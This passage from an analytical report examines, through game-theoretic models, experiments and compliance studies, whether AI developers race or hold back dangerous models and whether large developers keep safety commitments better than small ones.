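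Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that danger alone would not stop the race, however large the danger. Ordinarily, a firm that might make an expensive and irreversible mistake should wait until it knows more, and the bigger the possible loss, the longer it should wait. Tan's two players lack this reason to wait, because a catastrophe would ruin both of them no matter who caused it.

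The argument is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Let *W* be the expected value of deploying first, *S* the value of coming second, *p* the probability of ruin and *D* its cost to each player. A player that deploys first expects *W* − *pD*. If it waits and the other deploys, it expects *S* − *pD*. It therefore deploys whenever

*W* − *pD* > *S* − *pD*, which is the same as *W* > *S*.

The harm from ruin, *D*, does not affect the decision to deploy, though a larger *D* makes the expected result worse. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, so deploying first is nearly always better. He calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as *D* increases. He also expects the race to continue after smaller disasters, because the prize for winning would remain intact.

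The cancellation depends on the assumption that a player faces the same risk of ruin whether it deploys or waits. If waiting reduces the probability from *p* to *p*′, the player deploys only when

*W* − *S* > (*p* − *p*′) × *D*,

and the size of the danger matters again. Suppose that coming first rather than second is worth $50 billion and that ruin would cost the firm $500 billion. If waiting lowers the risk from 20% to 5%, it saves the firm $75 billion in expected losses, and the firm should wait. If a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, waiting saves nothing.

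Reality is probably somewhere between these cases. The rival might need more time or take better precautions, and a second dangerous system would add some risk. A company that comes second can also do well in today's market, where several companies sell competing models. Tan's argument applies best when developers expect the first AGI to give its owner lasting dominance.

Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, while his already expect the opponent to speed up. A shared danger might therefore support a promise early on but do little to enforce it once each developer believes the other is about to launch.

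### When customers bear the harm

In most markets, firms compete on safety as well as price, because people avoid airlines that crash and food that makes them ill. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this reasoning to firms that build products on someone else's language model. One example is competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

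In the model, the provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then make their own safety investments, for example by training the AI model on extra data, and finally compete for customers. Accidents cost a firm money through fines or a damaged reputation, so safety work lowers its costs. Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

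An example using Tsoy's formulas shows why. Suppose that two firms sell fairly similar products and each earns $57.6 million. One firm makes its chatbot safer, which lowers its costs by a quarter. Its profit rises to $86.0 million, before paying for the improvement, and its rival's falls to $51.4 million. The firm would therefore pay up to $28.4 million for an improvement that raises the two firms' combined profit by only $22.2 million, because the other $6.2 million of its gain is profit that its rival loses.

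However, the provider may invest too little in safety. Its safety work helps every firm that uses its language model, but the fees it negotiates do not fully reward it for that benefit. This matters because the companies that promise not to deploy are themselves providers. The result covers only ordinary accidents, since Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes in the main model that the firms using the language model, not its provider, bear the costs of accidents.

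Whether competition helps depends largely on who suffers the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 a year per customer and prevents $1,000 of expected damage. If customers would suffer $900 of this damage, they should be willing to pay up to $900, and a developer that offers the safeguard will win business. If outsiders would instead suffer $990 of it, customers should be willing to pay only $10. A developer that added the safeguard would then lose money or customers, although society would gain a net $800.

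Customers may also refuse to pay for a safeguard if they cannot tell whether it works, even when they would suffer most of the damage. Commercial pressure to add safeguards is weakest when the danger is to people other than the customers, as with Mythos, and promises not to deploy mostly concern dangers of this kind.

Competition can delay deployment for another reason. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can either launch immediately or test their product first. An early launch reveals whether the technology is safe, and because they use similar technology, each firm can learn from the other's launch. At moderate risk, the firms may launch too early because each wants an advantage. At somewhat higher risk, each may wait for the other to go first, even when launching would increase their joint profits. If the risk is higher still, neither launches.

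This model assumes that firms can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, so it does not apply to AI systems whose weights anyone can download. Under some conditions, it has two stable outcomes, one in which both firms launch early and one in which both wait. In that case, a firm launches early mainly because it expects its rival to do so. A believable promise from the rival to wait could remove that expectation without changing the profits at stake.

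### Races in the laboratory

The models rely on assumptions about how people respond to incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant represented a company and played against one other person.

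In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more money right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who always chose Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who chose it less often.

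The payoffs created a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect only 27 units in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But a player whose opponent always chose Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice, which raised the player's expected earnings to about 103 units in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group.

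The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but after the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. Their willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict what they chose either. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, so a much lower risk did make some difference.

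In one follow-up analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The link was weaker, and only borderline significant, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which allowed for general differences between pairs.

The evidence about falling behind is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. This was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

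A laboratory game can test whether people behave as a theory predicts under controlled incentives. This game suggests that people may copy a rival's risky choice even when the risk to themselves is large. It cannot show that competition caused the risky choices, because every player had one rival and the same prize. Unsafe choices did not endanger anyone outside the race, and players could not make promises. Players could also earn at most £7, while an AI company has billions at stake and answers to a board. A closer test would vary the number of rivals and the prize, and let players announce limits before the race.

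Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time. Individual people varied widely in how they played, while most of the models kept to a few patterns.

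It is unclear how well language models understand such a game. Pham and colleagues separately tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37.0% of the time and the expected payoff 16.7% of the time.

In simulated races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. The effect of falling behind depended on how the prompt described the company's executive. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Because changing the description reversed the pattern, these races are poor evidence of how a real company would behave under pressure from a rival.

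## If one developer holds back, do its rivals follow?

A common objection to holding back a dangerous system is that a less careful developer will deploy a similar one anyway. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), each company can slow only itself, so one that pauses alone could lose its place among the leaders "while the world is no safer". It could also be left with enormous bills for computing power. The paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and many of these run for years.

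The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that a company can lose market share by delaying. Whether the delay makes anyone safer depends on how rivals respond.

### What the argument assumes

Suppose a system adds a 0.1% chance of disaster for each month it is in use, and that better defences will make it harmless after two years. Releasing it now adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk. A rival is working on a similar system. Once one system is available, a second adds no further danger, except in the third row:

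| What the rival does | Risk the developer prevents by withholding its system |
|---|---|
| Launches one month from now | 0.1 points |
| Launches six months from now | 0.6 points |
| Launches six months from now, and the risks of the two systems add up | 2.4 points |
| Planned to launch in six months, but waits a further six | 1.2 points |
| Planned to launch in six months, but sees an opening and launches in three | 0.3 points |

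The objection is strongest in the first row, where the rival has a close substitute, will launch it soon and does not change its plans. Even then, a delay can be useful. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, its partners had about six months to repair software before a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos. But restraint could increase the risk if customers moved from a careful developer's system to a more dangerous one.

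Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the assumption that rivals do not react to each other. They write mainly about countries, but their reasoning also applies to companies. No rival is certain to race regardless of what others do, and a developer that speeds up because it expects its rivals to race may convince them that they have to, which would make its expectation true.

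### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two firms' choices *strategic complements* if a step by one makes the same step more attractive to the other, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes that step less attractive. Restraint by AI developers could be either. If OpenAI delays a model, Google may feel less pressure and spend longer on testing, or it may hurry to win OpenAI's customers.

Even if one firm's restraint makes restraint more attractive to its rival, the rival may still do better by racing. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with such payoffs. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then argue that racing is more dangerous, and winning less decisive, than advocates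 of racing think, so they lower the payoff to 1 if both race and to 3 for a side that races alone.

With these numbers, a side that expects the other to hold back does equally well whether it races or holds back. But a side that expects the other to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice. Their case against racing therefore also relies on the benefits of cooperation and on being able to influence the other side.

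A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows how a greater danger can change the game. Let *W* be the value of winning, which the loser loses, and *D* the loss to each side if the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *q*. If neither side builds the system, both get 0. A side that builds it while the other holds back expects

(1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D*,

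which is positive only if *q* is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10%. Above it, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

The post responds to a commentator who argued that mutual restraint fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. In this model, the threshold is that high only if the harm from a disaster is no greater than the benefit of winning. That could be true for a firm, which can lose no more than its own value.

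In a stag hunt, a developer that believes its rival's promise to hold back has a reason to hold back too, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would race even if it believed the promise completely.

Some executives describe their situation as a stag hunt, in which each developer would prefer to hold back if the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements don't bind either company, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

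### When two firms can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when firms would slow down for the sake of their own profits. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race), which they can change at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Development is safe as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means developing at speed *g* to keep level with safety knowledge.

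If the firms' capabilities are *A*₁ and *A*₂, the first firm's profit at any moment is

e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂).

α measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's capability lowers that profit. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm's profit rises by about 2% if it advances by 0.01 and falls by about 1% if its rival does. If both advance by 0.01, both profits rise by about 1%.

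The hazard can grow as the firms get further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the *effective hazard* as the constant hazard at which a race starting level with safety would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. They compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

If both firms pace, profits grow more slowly, and each firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). Joint pacing is better for both if the effective hazard exceeds this amount. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because it loses its own progress without slowing its rival. With *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

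| Effective hazard | Result | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is stable, and permanent joint pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing are stable | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is stable, and constant racing is not | Above 1.0 |

Stable here means that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

Fudenberg and Koh's example has an effective hazard of 0.9, between the cutoffs. Two equal firms that start level with safety would both prefer to pace, because the present value of all future profits is then 0.40 times the current rate of profit, compared with 0.345 times if they race. But if one firm is slightly ahead and slows down to let its rival catch up, and the rival keeps racing, the first firm has to race again without its lead. It then gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start,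 so it does better not to slow down if its rival will keep racing.

The same slowdown benefits the leader if the follower starts pacing once it catches up, in which case the paper's formulas give the leader about 0.370. Compared with continuing to race, the leader would lose about 0.005 by slowing down if the follower kept racing, but gain about 0.025 if the follower joined in. It should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that the follower will join, provided that it can return to racing as soon as it learns that the follower won't.

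The leader in the example risks this little by slowing down because its lead is small. It earns about 35% more than the follower. If it earned more than about 2.4 times as much, it would give up so much while it waited that slowing down in this way would leave it worse off than racing, even if the follower slowed down too. A dominant developer may therefore be less willing than a narrow leader to wait for its rivals. The leader also prefers to race when capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because safety would take too long to catch up.

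Between the cutoffs, each firm needs to know that if it speeds up, its rival will too. An unconditional promise to stay slow would remove this threat and could tempt the rival to race. Exit clauses can therefore support restraint, though they can also lead companies to lower their safeguards one after another. An exit clause deters a rival only if it depends on what the rival actually does and the rival can't race unnoticed.

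Safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The hazard now exceeds both, so constant racing is no longer stable.

The most worrying case in the model is a danger that is too small to make firms slow down but may still be unacceptable to everyone else. This can happen because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

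### Models that rivals cannot see

A rival cannot respond to a model it doesn't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during this delay builds a lead before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but too late to prevent the lead.

Pacing fails however short the delay is if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and firms can sustain it however long the delay is if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is between the two and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing works only when the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the earlier values, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time. Those units do not correspond to months or years. The limit means that pacing breaks down if, by the time the rival's response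 reaches the market, secret racing could raise a firm's profit to more than about 1.84 times what pacing would have earned it.

If Anthropic and OpenAI each suspect the other of having much stronger unreleased models, like those their employees described in November, a promise about public launches may do little to reassure them. An outside evaluator who can see internal work would help each company learn of the other's progress sooner, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their progress in this way.

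*Racing to Ruin* examines the same problem with firms that cannot restart development once they stop. The danger depends only on the most advanced firm, and it ends when development ends. Suppose one firm has stopped, and one more month of development would raise the second firm's future profits by 5% but carry a 7% risk of losing them all. The second firm will stop too. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, the first can stop knowing that the second will follow.

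This reasoning fails if firms are too slow to detect what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms may then race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if it knew the other had stopped. A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. If trust is low, both firms race. If trust is moderate, they may stop or race, and if it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

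Faster detection does not always help. At moderate levels of trust, it can make a firm more willing to wait for its rival to stop first, because the firm loses less by waiting. Both firms may then delay stopping. When detection becomes faster still, stopping immediately is stable again.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, rivals match only part of a lab's restraint. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses once what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

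If each lab spends half of its computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter extends it only to about 22 months, partly because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. A large delay therefore requires a very large cut in capability research.

The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a racing lab accepted it. With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity κ (how strongly a head start improves the odds) and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, this hurdle is

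*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 0.25% + 0.5% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month.

The first term is the cost of receiving profits later. The second, the shared-hazard part, arises because each lab ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the other two. The third, the contest part, is the gain from taking the prize from a rival. Only the first term remains under a common rule, because the rule takes everyone's losses into account and no lab gains a lead when all of them slow down together.

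| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan then lets one lab hold back while the other two choose what is best for them:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the restrained share |
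|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one lab almost stops, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Gan's formulas imply that it would fall by about 14 points even if the rivals did not react. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the restrained lab's own withdrawal, because each racing lab creates a third of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, where only the most advanced firm matters, the same withdrawal would not reduce the risk if an equally advanced rival continued to race.

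Rivals could also speed up. When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make a small lead more valuable. For small changes from an even race among *N* labs, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab receives whether or not it wins. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 15 for five. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to spread between two labs than among five. Gan's main example is exactly on the threshold for three labs, so a very small slowdown would produce almost no response.

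These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend 50% on capability research and set the strength of the contest to match, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main example. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on 50%.

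The contest's share of the danger is also hard to measure, because the contest and the shared hazard strengthen each other. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it second, after the shared hazard, closes only 39%.

The labs in Gan's model cannot change course after they see what a rival does, so they cannot reward restraint or punish a broken promise. A voluntary pledge to develop at a common pace fails in the model because each lab gains by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, to leave the race unchanged.

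### Promises with a penalty

Penalties can make a voluntary promise worth keeping. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two-player races in which safe development is slower and more expensive than unsafe development, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose its gains. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the players as a group do better with unsafe development when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, players choose safety on their own. Between those levels, safety would be better for the group, but players tend to choose the unsafe option.

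Before a race, the players can agree to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. The other player or an outside institution can punish a player that breaks it, but a player that never agreed faces no penalty. In one version, punishment cuts the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever does best. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to agree to develop safely, do so if the other player also agreed, and punish anyone who broke the agreement. These players developed unsafely against anyone who refused to agree, so refusing gave no advantage over them. When punishment harmed the punisher as much as the violator, some players agreed and then broke the agreement.

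A blanket penalty also discouraged unsafe development when the risk was low, even though such development was beneficial in the model. Voluntary agreements avoided this problem because players could refuse them. But in the model, a disaster harms only the player that took the risk. If outsiders would suffer most of the harm, letting a developer opt out could be far too permissive.

### Which assumptions matter most

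How much one developer's restraint helps depends partly on the type of danger. If criminals need only one capable model to make a weapon, withholding a second model may do little, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. If the danger is that a lab loses control of its agents during testing, each lab is a separate source of accidents, and Gan's assumption is more realistic. The objection that someone else will deploy anyway is therefore weaker for accidents than for misuse.

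Whether rivals follow depends largely on what they can see and how quickly they can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other because each can react before the other gains a lasting lead, but the labs in Gan's model have no chance to react in time. Rivals can see a delayed launch more easily than a slowdown in training. As the number of competitors grows, each developer has more rivals to watch, and any one that refuses to slow down may restart the race.

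There is little direct evidence about how people respond to restraint. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to choose what their opponent had just chosen, but this is only weak evidence about companies. In an accompanying simulation, one set of assumptions favoured always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%. At 90%, it favoured starting with Safe and then responding to the opponent's last choice. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that greater danger makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but the simulation settings that produced these results had much less randomness than those that best fitted the players' behaviour.

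The companies' own record is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, which required little sacrifice at the time. But in 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly matched the other's delays, which were a greater sacrifice.

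## Do large developers keep such promises better than small ones?

There is no good evidence that large developers keep their safety promises better than small ones. Large companies tend to publish more about their safety work, but publishing is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. A developer's size probably matters less to whether it can be trusted than how much its future depends on the next launch.

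### Four kinds of size

A developer's size can mean its revenue, its share of the AI market, its technical lead over rivals, or its business outside AI. These do not always go together. By its own account, Anthropic had a lead of several months in February 2026, but its revenue that quarter was only about $4.7 billion, calculated by subtracting the second-quarter figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* from the half-year figure in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had passed $100 billion in quarterly revenue the year before, mostly from advertising.

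Size alone may make no difference to whether a developer keeps its promise. Suppose a launch would raise a developer's value by 1% and a disaster would wipe the developer out. A firm worth $5 billion would gain $50 million, and a firm worth $500 billion would gain $5 billion. Each could lose 100 times what it could gain, so each would do better on average by launching if the chance of disaster is below 1%. Size affects the decision only if it changes the ratio between what the firm could gain and what it could lose.

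### What a large firm has to lose

A business outside AI can change that ratio. If the same $5 billion launch would put a $3 trillion company at risk, and most of the company's value comes from advertising, it should hold back once the chance of ruin exceeds about 0.17%. This assumes that a disaster would ruin the advertising business too, which might happen if courts made the company pay for the damage.

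In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. A firm worth $5 billion could pay for 5% of a $100 billion disaster, while a firm worth $500 billion could pay for all of it. If the disaster cost $10 trillion, the larger firm could pay for only 5%. Greater size therefore gives a developer more reason to be careful mostly about disasters that are serious but not catastrophic, while promises not to deploy are mainly about catastrophes.

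A large market share can also weaken a developer's incentive to launch a new model. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces profits that the monopolist already earns. If a new model would earn $5 billion a year, a newcomer would gain the full amount, but a developer that would lose $4 billion a year in sales of its existing model would gain only $1 billion. However, if a rival is about to launch an equivalent model, the developer will lose many of those sales anyway and has much more reason to launch.

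Google's first public chatbot seems to fit this pattern. Google had developed a chatbot called LaMDA before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not released it widely. A chatbot that answers questions could draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff the company must move more cautiously than a startup because of the risk to its reputation. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023.

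A developer with a technical lead loses less by waiting. If it is six months ahead, it can delay for two months and still launch first, which it couldn't do with a one-month lead. Anthropic's current policy reflects this, since one of its main commitments to delay applies only while it has a significant lead. But a lead can also be a reason to hurry, because it shrinks as rivals improve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is far enough ahead does better to keep racing than to let its rival catch up.

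### What a large firm has to gain

Larger developers usually gain more from launching a system. A developer with ten times as many customers can earn roughly ten times as much from the same improvement, and a fault in the model can also reach ten times as many people.

Investors may expect growth that leaves little room for delay. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, counting employees' options and similar claims as shares. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay this much are betting that revenue will multiply, so a long delay could lower the company's value by far more than the sales lost during it.

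Governments may protect a very large developer from the consequences of its mistakes. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, so its collapse would also hurt the companies that supply its chips and data centres. Officials might therefore prefer to overlook a broken promise, and a developer that expects them to do so has less to lose by breaking one. But large developers can't be sure of such leniency. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company was already one of the most valuable in the industry.

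Warnings also have to pass through more levels of management in a large company. If each manager passes on a serious concern 90% of the time, it gets through two levels 81% of the time, but through six levels only 53% of the time. Secrecy makes this worse. Anthropic must show its complete risk report to 200 employees, less than 4% of the roughly 5,300 it had at the end of September, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

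### The firm that will fail anyway

A developer close to bankruptcy has the weakest reasons to keep a promise. Suppose a startup has $200 million left and will close within a year unless its next model succeeds. Launching gives it a 30% chance of becoming worth $3 billion, an expected gain of $900 million. Even if the launch had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the startup could lose only its remaining $200 million, so its expected loss would be at most $100 million, and it would soon have spent that money anyway. Economists call this kind of risk-taking by nearly bankrupt firms *gambling for resurrection*.

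Such a firm also gains little from a good reputation. If it has only a 50% chance of surviving each year, its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45. By the formula used earlier, each dollar per year it earns from being trusted is then worth $0.82 today, compared with $9 for a developer that is sure to survive.

Most startups cannot afford to train a frontier model, which limits the damage they can do. But a struggling startup could take a powerful model whose weights are public, remove the safeguards and sell access to it.

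A company that borrows heavily or makes large spending commitments to grow may become more like a desperate startup as it gets larger. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

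### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House on subjects such as safety testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the promises, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the team then settled the rest.

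The average was 53.3%, and scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven signatories of July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight signatories of September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| Ten companies outside the forum | 40.7% |

Signing early does not seem to explain the gap. The forum's six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) were among the first seven signatories. The other early signatory, a startup called Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the companies that signed in September.

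Financial size doesn't explain much either. The six most valuable companies in the study (Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta) scored 57.8% on average. Six companies that mainly depend on AI (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI) averaged 52.8%, a difference of one and a half indicators out of 30. In both groups, the companies with the most advanced language models generally scored highest.

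None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company held back a dangerous model. Every company got credit for reporting what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate either. Eleven got no marks for protecting their model weights, but some of them barely develop models, and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might keep a promise without publishing any evidence. Small companies may therefore score worse partly because they have fewer people to write reports.

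In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework, which is easier to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Nvidia and a small startup called Magic, had joined later. The list did not include the remaining six original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Samsung is many times larger than Magic, so revenue is again a poor guide to which companies keep their promises.

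California law now requires large developers to publish a framework, so publishing one is weaker evidence than it used to be that a large company keeps voluntary promises. Even before the law, a company could publish an excellent framework and then launch a model in violation of it.

### What airlines suggest

Safety is easier to measure in aviation because the authorities record accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest for the smaller carriers in the group. In a bad year, a smaller airline may have to cut maintenance and training budgets that a larger one could protect with its reserves.

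This supports the argument about firms close to failure, although poor management could have caused both the low profits and the accidents. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an airline's customers are the main victims of its crashes and so have more reason to object to poor safety than an AI developer's customers do. If financial trouble made airlines less safe despite that pressure, it might do more harm in AI. The study is better evidence about profits than about size, since even its smaller carriers were substantial companies.

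### Google and Meta compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

On this evidence, Google and Meta should find it easier to keep their promises than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Google and Meta fund their AI research with advertising revenue, so they could delay a model for a year without running out of money.

Large developers have not clearly kept their promises better than small ones. Google scored 76.7% and Meta 66.7% on the White House promises, while the smaller OpenAI and Anthropic scored 83.3% and 80.0%. In August 2025, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March but published details of the safety tests only weeks later. It had called the March version experimental, which shows that whether a company has kept such a promise can depend on what it counts as deployment.

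A company with income from other businesses can better afford to delay a release, but it can also keep competing in AI at a loss for years. Google may also see AI as a threat to its search advertising, in which case it would be launching models to defend its main business.

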